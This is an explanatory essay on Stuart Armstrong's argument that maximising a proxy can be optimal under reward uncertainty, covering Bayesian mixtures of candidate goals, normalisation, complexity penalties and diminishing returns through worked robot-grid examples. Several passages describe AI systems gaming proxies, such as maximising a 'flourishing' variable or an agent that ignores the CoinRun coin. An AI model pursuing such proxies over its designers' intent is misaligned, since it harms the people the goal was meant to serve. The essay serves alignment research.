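# When Maximising a Proxy Is Right: Stuart Armstrong's "When Goodharting Is Optimal"

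## Goodhart's law and the robot with two possible goals

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people optimise it. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that statistical patterns usually break down when people use them to control events. *Goodhart's Law*, a reference page on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and artificial intelligence, gives the example of a Soviet shoe factory. The number of shoes the factory made had been a good guide to its productivity, but once planners graded it on that number, it soon began making large numbers of tiny, useless shoes.

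The shoe count in that story is a proxy, a quantity that someone optimises in place of the one they intend. AI researchers run into proxies constantly because they often specify a system's goal as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation or history. The system then tries to make that number large. (The literature also uses the term "utility function", which means the same thing here.) A reward function simple enough to write down will usually capture only part of what its designer wants, and a strong optimiser will maximise it even where doing so conflicts with the designer's wishes. Maximising a proxy at the expense of the goal it stands for is usually called "Goodharting".

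In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as the collapse under optimisation of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They build on a taxonomy of four ways this can happen, which Garrabrant had posted on LessWrong a few months earlier.

- Regressional Goodhart: the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting for high proxy scores also selects for noise.
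- Extremal Goodhart: optimisation pushes the world into unusual states, where the relationship that held in ordinary ones breaks down.
- Causal Goodhart: someone intervenes to raise the proxy, and the intervention itself cuts or weakens its link to the goal.
- Adversarial Goodhart: another agent, with goals of its own, takes advantage of the choice of proxy.

Because a good reward function is hard to write down, one might prefer a machine that learns what people want. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, describes this approach, value learning, as letting agents acquire their values from their programmers, other humans or their environment. Such an agent starts with a set of candidate reward functions, each with a probability of being the one that captures what people want, which Armstrong calls the ideal reward function. It then needs a way to act under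 this uncertainty.

The standard proposal is to maximise a Bayesian mixture, which is the sum of the candidate goals, each multiplied by its probability. With two candidates *A* and *B* and probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, the mixture is *pA* + (1 − *p*)*B*. A cruder method is to maximise only the most probable candidate. Armstrong calls this "maximum likelihood maximisation"; here it is called most-likely-goal maximisation. In general the two methods lead to different actions, but they agree in the example that follows.

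*When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) appeared on 19 December 2019 on LessWrong and its sister site for technical work, the Alignment Forum. It falls in the middle of a longer argument. In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018), Armstrong had claimed that ordinary expected-utility maximisation copes with Goodhart's law as long as designers put all their knowledge and uncertainty into the utility function. Demski replied in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019) that averaging several not-quite-right functions may only produce another not-quite-right function. In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), Armstrong still defended mixtures of functions, but granted that the problem never goes away if the function omits a variable that people care about.

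### Three squares, two candidates

The 2019 post opens with a robot on a row of three squares: left, centre and right. Each turn, the robot can move one square or stay put. There are two candidate reward functions. The left candidate gives a reward of 1 for each turn the robot spends on the left square, the right candidate gives 1 for each turn on the right square, and both give 0 otherwise. The robot assigns a probability of 50.1% to the left candidate and 49.9% to the right.

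The robot gets an expected reward of 0.501 × 1 + 0.499 × 0 = 0.501 for each turn it stays on the left square, and 0.499 for each turn it stays on the right. Splitting its time between them does no better. If it spends a fraction *l* of its turns on the left and a fraction *r* on the right, its expected reward per turn is 0.501*l* + 0.499*r*, and since *l* and *r* cannot add up to more than 1, this is highest when *l* = 1. Each turn shifted from right to left adds 0.002, no matter how many turns the robot has already spent on the left. So it goes left and stays there forever, even though the probabilities of the two goals differ by only a fifth of a percentage point.

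Armstrong admits that this feels wrong, because the right-hand candidate is almost as likely to be correct but has no influence on what the robot does. The natural remedy is for the robot to split its time, spending *k* turns on the left, one crossing the centre, *k* on the right, and one crossing back. That cycle lasts 2*k* + 2 turns and scores *k* under each candidate, an average of *k*/(2*k* + 2) per turn.

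| What the robot does | Left candidate, per turn | Right candidate, per turn | Expected reward, per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays on the left | 1 | 0 | 0.501 |
| Stays on the right | 0 | 1 | 0.499 |
| Alternates, *k* = 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Alternates, *k* = 9 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Alternates, *k* = 99 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| Tosses a fair coin once, then stays on the side it picks | 0.5 (average) | 0.5 (average) | 0.5 |

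Alternation always falls short of one half, by exactly 1/(2*k* + 2), because the robot earns nothing under either goal while it crosses the centre. Longer stays reduce this loss but never eliminate it. They also make alternating look much like choosing one side. If *k* is a million, an observer who watched only the first half-million turns would see the robot serve a single goal.

Six months earlier, a commenter on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* had used the same gamble to question whether uncertainty over goals makes an agent cautious. The commenter described a powerful AI that thinks it equally likely that its job is to maximise paperclips or to maximise staples. This uncertainty gives the AI no reason to make some of each. Unless a single object serves well as both, it will fill the universe with whichever is more efficient to produce and give the other hypothesis no weight. Armstrong agrees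 that the AI would behave this way, but disputes that anything is wrong with it.

### Before and after the probabilities

His defence depends on when an agent judges the robot's policy. A right-maximiser, an agent whose only aim is the right candidate, would have good reason to object if it knew the robot's actual probabilities, because the robot's policy yields it nothing. It would want the robot to go right or, failing that, to alternate.

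Now suppose the question is asked before it is known which candidate is more probable. A robot is unsure between the right candidate and one other, and whenever one gives any reward, the other gives zero. The right candidate is equally likely to turn out the more probable or the less probable of the two, and the robot has no further way of telling which is correct. Armstrong's answer to whether the robot should maximise the more probable candidate is "a bold YES!!" Under this policy, the right-maximiser gets 1 per turn if its candidate is the more probable one and 0 otherwise. That averages 0.5, compared with 0.45 for alternation with *k* = 9 and 0.25 with *k* = 1.

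The right-maximiser endorses the rule ex ante, before it knows which candidate has the higher probability, and rejects it ex post, once it knows that its own candidate has the lower one. This is not inconsistent. Two people who both want the only ticket to a concert might agree to toss a coin for it, because if they swapped places at intervals, each would miss some of the music at every changeover. The loser will be sorry afterwards, even though the coin toss was the better arrangement to agree to.

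No rule that treats the two candidates alike can do better than "maximise the favoured one". The robot occupies at most one of the two rewarded squares on any turn, so the candidates' rewards add up to at most 1 per turn. A rule that treats the candidates alike must give each the same expected reward, which is therefore at most 0.5 per turn. "Maximise the favoured one" achieves 0.5.

Armstrong points out that the ex ante argument supports two other rules equally well: maximise the *less* probable candidate, or pick one at random. Before we know which candidate is favoured, all three rules amount to choosing one blindly and sticking to it. The argument therefore supports commitment over sharing, but it doesn't show which candidate the robot should commit to. The robot's mixture of probabilities gives it a reason to choose the favoured one. If those probabilities are well calibrated, the favoured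 candidate is correct 50.1% of the time, so following it is worth 0.501 per turn, against 0.5 for picking at random and 0.499 for following the less probable candidate.

A commenter on LessWrong found the set-up strange. A right-maximiser presumably finds policies that score well on the "right" candidate, so one can ask it which of two policies puts a robot on the right square more often. It is much less clear what it would mean to ask it how another robot should handle its own uncertainty, and Armstrong's argument seems to need an answer to that question.

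The reply in the same discussion replaces the question with a choice by putting the right-maximiser in a world where it can influence a second robot. To fill in the details, suppose that the right-maximiser's reward counts the turns the second robot spends on the right square, and that it must set the second robot's rule before a fair coin decides which candidate that robot will favour. "Maximise the favoured candidate" is then worth 0.5 per turn and "alternate with *k* = 9" is worth 0.45, so the right-maximiser picks the first. If it chooses after the coin has selected the left, the values are 0 and 0.45, so it picks alternation. Ordinary maximising therefore gives both of Armstrong's verdicts, without any need to work out what a reward function would prefer.

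The repair works, but it depends on a restriction. If the right-maximiser could give any instruction, it would tell the second robot to go right and stay there, for a reward of 1 per turn. It endorses "maximise the favoured candidate" only because it has to choose among rules that don't mention either candidate by name. This seems a fair restriction if the aim is to find a policy for a robot that does not know which goal is correct. But it limits the sense in which the two reward functions agree, and Armstrong acknowledges this by saying that they concur "given those constraints".

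### What the example takes for granted

Several features of the grid carry the argument, and it is easier to see what they do by changing them one at a time.

The robot can pursue one candidate goal only by giving up the other, so maximising the mixture and maximising the more probable goal lead it to the same choice here. If a fourth square scored reasonably well on both goals, the robot might do best to stand there.

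The two candidate goals are also equally easy to satisfy, since each gives a reward of 1 per turn on a square one step from the centre. If the right square gave 2 instead, a robot maximising the mixture would go right, for an expected reward of 0.998 per turn, even though the candidate that rewards the right square is less probable.

Value is linear, so the millionth turn on a square is worth as much as the first. The calculation with *l* and *r* depends on this, as does the right-maximiser's preference for a 50% chance of everything over a guaranteed 0.45. If later turns were worth less than earlier ones, the robot would have a reason to visit both ends.

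The right-maximiser accepts the rule because its goal was as likely as the other to end up with the higher probability. Someone who suspected that their goal would end up with the lower probability would expect less than 0.5 and might well refuse.

Finally, the robot cannot learn any more. Its 50.1% will be 50.1% forever, and it has nobody to ask.

The centre square matters too, though less than it may appear. Without it, left and right would be neighbours, and a robot that switched sides every turn would give each candidate exactly 0.5. The right-maximiser would then be indifferent, ex ante, between sharing and commitment, while the mixture would still favour staying left, by 0.501 to 0.5. The time lost in crossing therefore turns a tie into a strict preference for commitment, whose strength depends on how long crossing takes.

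### Why people fear it anyway

If an agent can be right to Goodhart, and if the policy is acceptable beforehand even by the standard of the goal that loses out, then we need to explain why people expect Goodharting to lead to disaster. Armstrong argues that the cases people worry about differ from the robot's, and that people know this, at least tacitly. They fear the outcome because they have "key information about the reward functions" that they have not managed to give the agent. The post's thesis is that this fear is evidence about human values.

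In the grid example, an onlooker might object that the robot should have gone right instead of settling on the left square, or should at least have divided its time between the two. If the onlooker knows only what the robot knows, the objection has no basis, because the robot did the best anyone could with those probabilities. The objection is sound only if the onlooker knows something the robot doesn't, such as that the goal favouring the right square is the correct one, or that a few turns on each square are worth more than many turns on one.

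Armstrong (2019) had worked out a more explicit version two months earlier, in *All I know is Goodhart*. He considers a factory whose true goal is the number of nails it makes, *N*, and whose proxy is the number of straight pieces of metal, *M*. The difference, *D*, is *N* − *M*. An agent that knows *M*, and thinks any given *D* is exactly as likely as its negative, averages *M* + *D* with *M* − *D*. The *D*s cancel, so the agent blindly maximises *M*. Suppose all-out production gives a million pieces of metal and no nails. This scores zero on the true goal and two million on the mirror-image goal, *M* − *D*, which equals 2*M* − *N*. The average is one million, which equals *M*.

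The odd part is the mirror-image goal, twice the metal minus the nails, which nobody wants. Anyone alarmed by the factory has already ruled that goal out, and for an agent with the same information, the two possibilities no longer cancel. Armstrong expresses this alarm as an inequality, in which the true goal does better under some default policy than under the policy that maximises the proxy. An agent that accepts the inequality will generally not maximise *M* alone. It is unclear how much this helps. One commenter pointed out that the inequality concerns a single policy, so the agent may just find a different one that scores as high on the proxy and is as bad for the goal. A reply conceded that a single bit of information is of limited use.

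*The reverse Goodhart problem* (Armstrong, 2021) generalises the construction. For any goal and proxy that diverge harmfully under optimisation, twice the proxy minus the goal is another possible goal, and maximising the same proxy serves that goal better than expected. In one less contrived case, someone who wants to raise total or average welfare uses "do the best for the worst off" as a cautious proxy, and the true goal can increase by more than the proxy. Trivially, a proxy is never a better target than the goal itself. The further claim that maximising the proxy eventually damages the goal is true of some pairs and false of others, so a person who expects it in a particular case is relying on knowledge of that case.

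This part of the argument is persuasive, but it infers what people value from their fear of maximising a proxy, and so assumes that the fear is well founded. People learned to distrust proxies largely from schools, factories and governments, where the people being measured have their own reasons to game the measure. Some of that distrust may be habit, from which an agent could learn little about what people value. Armstrong's inference is stronger when the worried person can say what would go wrong.

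He does try to say it. At the end of *When Goodharting is optimal* he gives four conditions under which, he concludes, people should not unduly fear Goodhart effects:

1. The agent maximises a Bayesian mixture of the candidates, and not merely the most probable one.
2. The ideal reward function is among the candidates, and nothing in the learning process penalises its probability.
3. The candidates are normalised, that is, rescaled so that none dominates merely because its numbers are larger.
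4. If the ideal reward function has diminishing returns, so that each further unit of a good adds less value than the one before, the learning process explicitly includes that fact.

Only the fourth condition is purely about what human values are like. The first concerns how the agent chooses, and the other two concern the probability it gives human values and the units in which it measures them. The fear may therefore be evidence about the learning process as much as about the values. Armstrong thinks the second condition is the hardest to ensure.

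## Probability and scale: when the right goal is outweighed or missing

The phrase "unlikely vs likely" in the full title of Armstrong's 2019 post refers to the probability that the agent assigns to the ideal reward function. The robot on the three squares had two candidate reward functions that were almost equally probable and offered equal rewards. An agent that learns its goals from people may be worse off if it gives the ideal function a tiny probability, or none at all, or measures a rival in larger units. Armstrong's first three conditions deal with how an agent combines its candidates, which ones it considers and how it scales them.

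### The mixture and the most likely goal

Suppose an agent has three candidate goals, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and two options. Option A gives a reward of 1 if the first goal is correct and 0 otherwise. Option B gives 0 if the first goal is correct and 1 otherwise. If the agent maximises the most likely goal, it chooses A, for an expected reward of 0.4. If it maximises the probability-weighted mixture, it chooses B, for an expected reward of 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. B does better because the first goal is more likely to be wrong than right, and B serves both of the alternatives.

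The gap between following the most likely goal and maximising the average of the candidates can be much larger. If one candidate has a probability of 2% and 98 others have 1% each, an agent following the most likely one may pass up an action that is right in 98 cases out of 100. Armstrong suggests that regressional Goodhart, where the proxy is the goal plus noise, often seems tractable because the average is almost identical to the most probable candidate, so following that candidate does well.

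Rohin Shah, commenting on Armstrong's post, noted that both methods usually do badly if the agent can still gather information about the true reward. In the example above, suppose the agent could give up 0.1 of reward to find out which candidate is correct. It could then choose the right option every time and net 0.9, compared with 0.6 if it acted on the mixture immediately. Armstrong agreed that things go wrong when an agent that is still learning behaves as if it were not. His first condition therefore makes most sense for an agent that can learn nothing more of use about the true reward, or for one that includes the value of future information when it compares its options.

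### When the ideal goal starts behind

The right-maximiser accepted "maximise the favoured candidate" because its own goal was as likely as the other to be favoured. Armstrong thinks this assumption of equal likelihood typically fails in the cases people worry about. Proxies tend to be too simple and to leave out key features of what people want. Any penalty on complexity, whether designers add it or it comes with the learning method, will then make the ideal function less probable than unsuitable alternatives.

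A standard complexity penalty halves a hypothesis's starting probability for each extra bit needed to write it down. If the ideal function is 10 bits longer than a proxy, its starting probability is 1/2¹⁰, or 1/1024, of the proxy's. Ten bits is barely more than one typed character, and a description of what people want is presumably longer than a crude proxy by much more than that.

Evidence can offset the ideal function's lower prior probability. An observation that is twice as likely under the ideal function as under the proxy doubles the odds in favour of the ideal function, so ten such observations cancel a penalty of 10 bits. But an observation that both goals predict equally well does not change the odds, however often it recurs.

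In the video game CoinRun, the player has to reach a coin, which by default is always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "get to the end" fit every training level equally well. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats an experiment by Di Langosco and colleagues in which an agent trained on these levels then plays levels with the coin in the middle. The agent runs to the end and typically ignores the coin. An agent trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each level went on to collect coins placed anywhere in a level.

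In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) argue that failures of this kind occur because the training data fit more than one goal, and the AI selects the simplest. The game-playing agent has no explicit list of candidate goals with probabilities attached, so this is an interpretation of its behaviour. The interpretation fits the second result, because the agent learned to collect the coin when its training levels separated the two goals.

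Armstrong would prefer to make the ideal function more probable. His second choice is to force the agent to be "fairer" between its candidates than their probabilities warrant. One way is to maximise the minimum, which means choosing whatever gives the worst-off candidate the most. He argues against this rule in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*. His example has a trillion trillion variables, only one of which has to stay positive for anything to have value. An agent that maximises the minimum will treat all of them as vital. If one is already negative, it will give up almost everything else for a minute chance of raising that one above zero.

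Armstrong argues that any good reason for preferring the minimum is information that designers can put into the mixture. This works for reasons they can state. He allows that a cruder rule might be safer in practice if people are bad at describing their own preferences, which is a real possibility given how the ideal function came to be improbable.

### When the ideal goal is absent

The ideal function may also be missing from the list. The agent then gives it a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise.

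Armstrong had tried to avoid this outcome by making the list broad. *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a robot that crosses a grid to reach a flag. It loses 1 point for each turn it takes and 100 for running over a baby, so it steers around the baby and smashes some vases. Its designers valued the vases too, but had not thought to include a penalty for breaking them.

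Armstrong's solution presents the baby as one example of the things people value. The robot learns that people value about one object in six, each a tenth as much as a baby. It then takes a longer route that runs over only two unknown objects, for an expected score of −9 − 10 × 2/6, or about −12.3. It can also learn that its designers are overconfident. If they have raised their estimate of the share of valued objects from one in twelve to one in nine and then to one in six, and each figure has turned out too low, the robot can raise its own estimate directly to one in three.

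This works because the designers got wrong a number that the robot already treats as uncertain. Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, asked how the AI would ever deduce that the designers were wrong if they gave a value of 0, with no stated uncertainty, to some kind of computation that is in fact terribly bad. Armstrong replied that this part of the proposal was "more aspirational and underdevelopped".

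Demski wrote *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* partly in response to that post, and generalised the worry. Strong guarantees for Bayesian methods often require realizability, the assumption that at least one of the agent's hypotheses is true. But an agent is a small part of the world it models, so the world is more complicated than any probability distribution the agent can explicitly use. Without realizability, its beliefs may oscillate forever as evidence comes in.

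In reply, Armstrong agreed that his approach needs realizability, but said that his research guarantees it by definition. He defines human preferences as the result of a specified process that uses some normative assumptions to turn observations into values. As long as the set of possible results is large enough, it contains the correct one. Demski was not fully persuaded, partly because people "don't really have a utility function, not exactly". Armstrong's definition guarantees that the set contains a correct answer only because the process determines what counts as correct, so people could still look at the result and find that they do not want it.

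*AISC team report*, a 2023 follow-up by the research programme AI Safety Camp to Demski's essay, adds a practical difficulty. An agent with an ideal probability distribution over possible goals would avoid Goodhart's law as far as its knowledge allowed. But the actions that look best are usually very different from the ones designers have plenty of data on, so the agent relies most on its starting assumptions where nobody has been able to check them.

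#### Adding what was left out

In his 2021 post, Armstrong treats leaving a variable out of an agent's target as a more serious error than misjudging how many of the listed variables people care about. Misjudging the number changes the terms of the mixture by constant factors, which tends to have a small effect, but the agent may completely sacrifice a variable that was left out. An AI whose target includes only world GDP and human survival will give no weight to human happiness, because no function of those two variables measures it. Designers can therefore be imprecise about probabilities, provided that their list of variables is complete.

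Nobody can write a complete list in advance, so Armstrong has worked on ways for an AI to extend it. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he uses "model splintering" for what happens when the concepts a goal is built on break down in a new situation, and "concept extrapolation" for the task of carrying the goal over to that situation.

In one of Armstrong's examples, an AI gets rewards for images of smiling people. Every such image has the word "happy" written on it, and every image of an unsmiling person has the word "sad". At first the AI doesn't need to distinguish the expression from the word. Later it learns to change the words, and can produce an unsmiling face marked "happy". Armstrong wants the AI to detect then that the expression and the word no longer always match, and to generate a separate candidate goal for each. The list of candidates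 therefore grows as the AI learns more.

An image has many features, and the AI needs a way to tell which of them matter. Armstrong illustrates this with pictures of one handwritten digit above another, either two zeros or two ones. A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit would also distinguish the two kinds of picture. If the AI then sees many unlabelled pictures of a zero above a one, it has a reason to treat the top and bottom digits as separate features. Different unlabelled pictures would suggest dividing the image into different features.

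A longer list does not solve the problem of the low starting probability. Armstrong describes an AI that learns from videos of happy people, and notes that "make videos like these" will always fit its training data best. "Make actual people happy" will be less probable, but he thinks an AI with a good model of the world would find it easily, since it explains the data much better than stock prices or the moons of Jupiter would. He says he strongly believes this but has not proved it. Even if he is right, designers still need a way to rule out the video-making goal, which would rank above the intended one.

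The published demonstration is small. Armstrong and colleagues report that an agent using their concept extrapolation algorithm solves the CoinRun challenge, which they describe as a simplified example. The game has two obvious candidate goals, and a level that separates them is easy to construct.

### Putting the goals on one scale

The third condition is needed because the scale of a reward function is arbitrary. Multiplying every reward by 100 leaves the ranking of options unchanged, so an agent with no other goal behaves as before. In a mixture, though, it gives the function 100 times as much weight. A 1% probability on a function worth 100*R* contributes 0.01 × 100*R* = *R*, as much as certainty about a function worth *R*.

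A commenter on Armstrong's post described the effect in terms of probabilities. If two candidates have probabilities *p* and *q*, and someone multiplies their rewards by *s* and *t*, the agent acts as though the first candidate had a probability of *ps*/(*ps* + *qt*). For example, if a candidate has a probability of 10% and its rewards are 20 times larger than those of its only rival, the agent will treat its probability as 2/2.9, or about 69%. By the same reasoning, shrinking the ideal function's rewards by a factor of 1024 does the same damage as a penalty of 10 bits, so protecting the function's probability doesn't help if its scale is left to chance.

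The ideal function is likely to do badly if the functions' scales are not adjusted. Armstrong contrasts giving people flourishing lives, which is hard, with increasing a variable labelled "humans have flourishing lives", which is easy. An agent that maximises the mixture will put its resources where they earn the most expected reward, so it will favour increasing the variable.

This happens even if the ideal function is only of average difficulty to satisfy. Armstrong compares it to the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder at an auction tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. Similarly, an agent with many candidate functions will focus on the few that are unusually easy to optimise and not too improbable. Suppose there are a thousand equally probable candidates, one of which assigns 2,000 to an easy trick while the rest assign 1 to a sensible action. The trick has an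 expected value of 2, and the sensible action 0.999. Armstrong counts some cases of extremal Goodhart as examples of this, namely those where a function reaches enormous values in situations nobody foresaw.

He considers the problem solved in principle, because he thinks all the standard methods of normalisation remove it entirely and introduce only small distortions. The simplest method rescales every candidate so that its worst possible outcome scores 0 and its best scores 1. In *Best utility normalisation method to date?* he says he has long liked another method, mean-max, which rescales every candidate so that its best policy outscores a random policy by the same amount. He concedes that "random policy" is not well defined.

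That concession can matter a lot. Suppose an agent has ten policies and two candidates. The first candidate has a probability of 80% and assigns 1 to policy 1 and 0 to the other nine. The second has a probability of 20% and assigns 0 to policy 1 and 1 to each of the others. Both already range from 0 to 1, so the simplest method leaves them unchanged, and the agent chooses policy 1, which has an expected value of 0.8, compared with 0.2 for each of the others.

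Under mean-max, a random policy scores 0.1 for the first candidate and 0.9 for the second, which is 0.9 and 0.1 below their maximums. Scaling both gaps to 1 multiplies the first candidate's rewards by about 1.1 and the second's by 10. Policy 1 then has an expected value of about 0.89 and any other policy has 2, so the agent abandons a goal that is 80% likely to be correct. Counting the nine interchangeable policies as one makes the gaps equal, and the agent returns to policy 1. Normalisation stops a candidate from winning just because its numbers are large, but the choice of method can still decide the outcome.

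### A minority goal can lose everything

Demski argues in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that the ideal function may have no effect on the agent's choices even if it is on the list and on a fair scale. A mixture of flawed functions might withstand more optimisation than any one of them before it fails, but Demski regards this as a difference of degree. An agent that maximises the mixture will still do something terrible by one candidate's standard if that brings moderate gains by the standards of many others. A candidate's weight sets the rate at which the agent trades it against the rest, but doesn't guarantee it a share of the resources.

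Demski first estimates that the true goal needs a weight above one half to guarantee that the agent gives it any consideration. Suppose it has a weight of 0.4 and the other candidates together have 0.6. Outcome X scores 0 on the true goal and 1 on the others, for a total of 0.6. Outcome Y scores 1 on the true goal and 0.2 on the others, for a total of 0.4 + 0.12 = 0.52. The agent chooses X despite its score of 0 on the true goal. If the true goal's weight were above one half, the agent would choose Y, because the true goal alone would contribute more than 0.5 to Y's total, while X's total would be below 0.5.

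Armstrong replied that this holds only if the true goal is roughly linear in resources. If losing some key variable causes a steep loss, as he thinks it does for human values, the agent will avoid that loss even when the true goal has a low weight. For example, if X scores −10 for the true goal instead of 0, its total falls to −4 + 0.6 = −3.4, and the agent chooses Y.

But this protection comes from the size of the loss, which the third condition limits. On a scale from 0 to 1, the −10 becomes 0 again, so the earlier result holds.

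| Rewards for the true goal | True goal in X | True goal in Y | Mixture in X | Mixture in Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.52 | X |
| Steep loss, not normalised | −10 | 1 | −3.4 | 0.52 | Y |
| Steep loss, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.52 | X |

Armstrong's reply still partly holds. A third outcome, mediocre but with the key variable intact, scores 0 for the true goal on the original scale. After rescaling it scores 10/11, or about 0.91, because nearly all of the range now lies between mediocrity and disaster. The agent will prefer this outcome to X as long as it lowers the other candidates' scores by less than about 0.61 out of 1. If avoiding disaster were worth only 0.1 to the true goal, the agent would accept a reduction of no more than about 0.07. Steep losses therefore still protect the true goal, but now only when avoiding them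 doesn't lower the other candidates' scores too much.

Demski also expected the worst case to be rare, because plausible candidates overlap. People take them seriously for similar reasons, so an outcome that is terrible for one will often be bad for others. In the example, the agent would switch to Y if Y scored more than 1/3 on the other candidates instead of 0.2.

*Using expected utility for Good(hart)* includes a model in which overlap between candidate goals protects the true one. People care about five known variables and 100 of another 1,000, but the agent does not know which 100. The value of an outcome is the lowest score among the variables people care about. There are roughly 6 × 10¹³⁹ possible sets of 100, so the true goal has a minuscule weight. The agent still does not sacrifice it, because each of the 1,000 variables appears in a tenth of the candidate goals, and neglecting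 one would ruin the outcome under all of those.

Armstrong then made some of the variables 40 times as hard to raise. When only a few are this hard to raise, the agent puts most of its effort into the others and accepts the risk that people care about the hard ones. When there are 40, the chance that none of them matters is only about 1.4%, and the agent has to look after them all. So a goal with a low weight can be safe if neglecting it would also harm enough other candidates. Demski thought that agreement among candidates learned from the same data might provide some of this protection, though probably not quite enough.

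### What one known fact can rule out

The errors cancel in the nail factory example from *All I know is Goodhart*, and the same happens for any proxy *V* whose error *D* is symmetric around zero. A policy's expected value then equals its score on *V*, so the best the agent can do is maximise the proxy, however large the errors are.

Suppose the agent learns that some default policy would serve the true goal better than maximising the proxy does. The maximising policy has the higher proxy score, so the error *D* must be worse under it than under the default, by more than the gap in proxy scores. If a particular *D* meets this condition, −*D* cannot, so at most one of each pair remains possible and the errors no longer average to zero.

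For example, suppose the default policy scores 0 on the proxy, with no error, while the maximising policy scores 10, with an error of either +15 or −15. At first, the agent values the maximising policy at 10. Once it learns that this policy does harm, it can rule out the +15 error, and the value falls to −5. Armstrong adds that knowing the policy does harm is more informative for stronger agents. The higher the proxy score an agent can reach, the larger the error must be to cancel it, so the agent can rule out more possibilities.

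A third policy, with a proxy score of 9 and its own error of +15 or −15, shows the limits of this. If that error is independent of the first one, the agent still values the policy at 9 and adopts it. If the two errors always have the same sign, the value is −6 and the agent keeps to the default. The commenter who pointed out this loophole suggested assuming that every policy with a very high proxy score does harm, but suspected that this might just be a complicated way of telling the agent to settle for a good enough score.

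Another commenter on *All I know is Goodhart* showed that the agent could know a good deal more and still not know when to stop. The true goal is *x* + 2*y*, the proxy is *x*, and *x* and *y* share a resource limit of 20. At the start *x* is 2 and *y* is 10, so the true goal is 22. Raising *x* to 10 brings it to 30. After that, each extra unit of *x* uses up a unit of *y*, and by the time *x* reaches 20 the true goal has fallen to 20. Even if the agent knew that the proxy omits exactly one variable and that both the goal and the limit are linear, it would still need to know how much of the resource is left and how valuable the missing variable is.

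The debate under *The reverse Goodhart problem* is about why people expect harm at all. One commenter objected that the mirror-image goal, twice the proxy minus the true goal, is more complicated than the true goal. Armstrong answered that it is almost as easy to define, since it only adds the proxy, which is simple by assumption. But if each extra bit of description halves a goal's starting weight, and the proxy takes 10 bits to describe, the mirror image starts with about a thousandth of the true goal's weight. An agent that penalises complexity this way, and so gives the proxy more weight than the true goal, would also give the true goal more weight than its mirror image. It would therefore not have started from symmetrical errors.

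A further comment gives an explanation that requires little knowledge of human values. Two quantities that are correlated in ordinary conditions will usually stop being correlated in extreme ones, unless there is a specific reason for the link to hold. Such a reason exists for GDP and "twice GDP minus human flourishing", because GDP appears in both, but not for GDP and human flourishing. If someone pushes GDP to extremes, flourishing should therefore move back towards its average level across possible worlds.

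Armstrong called this a useful classification. It weakens his claim that the fear of Goodharting must come from special knowledge of our values, but part of the claim still holds. A return to the average is a loss only if one starts above it, so people who fear Goodharting must believe that the present world is much better, by their values, than most of the worlds an optimiser could produce. A commenter on *All I know is Goodhart* had made a similar point in 2019, that Goodhart's law does damage when the true goal already has an unusually high value in the current world.

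## Diminishing returns and compromise between goals

The robot on the three squares settles on the left square for good because its millionth turn there is worth as much as its first. Armstrong's fourth condition covers goals without this property, which he thinks include human values. He doesn't consider a universe with twice as much friendship but no fun equivalent to an ideal one, and he counts a universe without people, or anything like them, as a failure, not just the zero point on a linear scale.

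Armstrong makes the idea of diminishing returns more precise with a test. If two small changes cancel out, so that the world is as good with both as with neither, then making both a million times larger will typically leave the world much worse. For example, if a world's value is √friendship + √fun and it has 100 units of each, trading one unit of fun for one of friendship leaves the value almost exactly at 20, but trading all 100 lowers it to about 14.1.

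### A robot that has to go back

To see how this changes the robot's behaviour, Armstrong alters its rewards. The *n*th turn on the left square now gives 1/(log *n* + 1) under the left candidate, and the right square works the same way under the right candidate. The first turn on a square gives 1, the tenth 0.30, the thousandth 0.13 and the millionth 0.07. He also adds a discount rate *γ* below 1, which multiplies a reward by *γ* for each turn of delay. Without discounting there is no best policy, because the ideal would be to spend infinitely many turns on the left and then infinitely many on the right.

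Armstrong finds that the best policy returns to both squares infinitely often, for any discount rate below 1 and any nonzero probabilities.

The robot eventually switches sides because the value of staying falls over time, while the value of leaving does not. Suppose *γ* is 0.99, the left candidate has a probability of 0.501, and the robot has never been to the right. If its next turn on the left is the *n*th, no later turn there can give a larger reward, so staying forever is worth at most 0.501/(1 − 0.99) × 1/(log *n* + 1), or 50.1/(log *n* + 1). That falls towards zero as *n* grows. If the robot leaves, it gets no reward on the centre square, but its first turn on the right is worth 0.99 × 0.499, or about 0.49, however long it has spent on the left, so leaving eventually becomes better than staying. The robot later goes back for the same reason, since the next turn on the left keeps its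 value while the robot is away.

The argument holds only if the rewards fall all the way to zero. If they levelled off at 0.5 per turn, the robot would eventually settle on the left again, because 0.501 × 0.5 is more than 0.499 × 0.5.

### How evenly the robot divides its time

The robot can visit both squares infinitely often and still divide its time very unevenly. Armstrong doesn't work out the split, but the calculation is short if one ignores travel and discounting. The robot does best by taking its next turn wherever probability times reward is higher, which keeps the two products roughly equal. If the left candidate is twice as likely as the right, then 2/(log *n*_L + 1) = 1/(log *n*_R + 1), where *n*_L and *n*_R are the turns spent on each side, so *n*_L = *e* × *n*_R². By the time the robot has spent 1,000 turns on the right, it has spent about 2.7 million on the left.

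| Reward for the *n*th turn | Left turns per 1,000 right turns, at 50.1% to 49.9% | Left turns per 1,000 right turns, at 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (original robot) | Never goes right | Never goes right |
| 1/(log *n* + 1) | 1,032 | About 2.7 million |
| 1/√*n* | 1,008 | 4,000 |
| 1/*n* | 1,004 | 2,000 |

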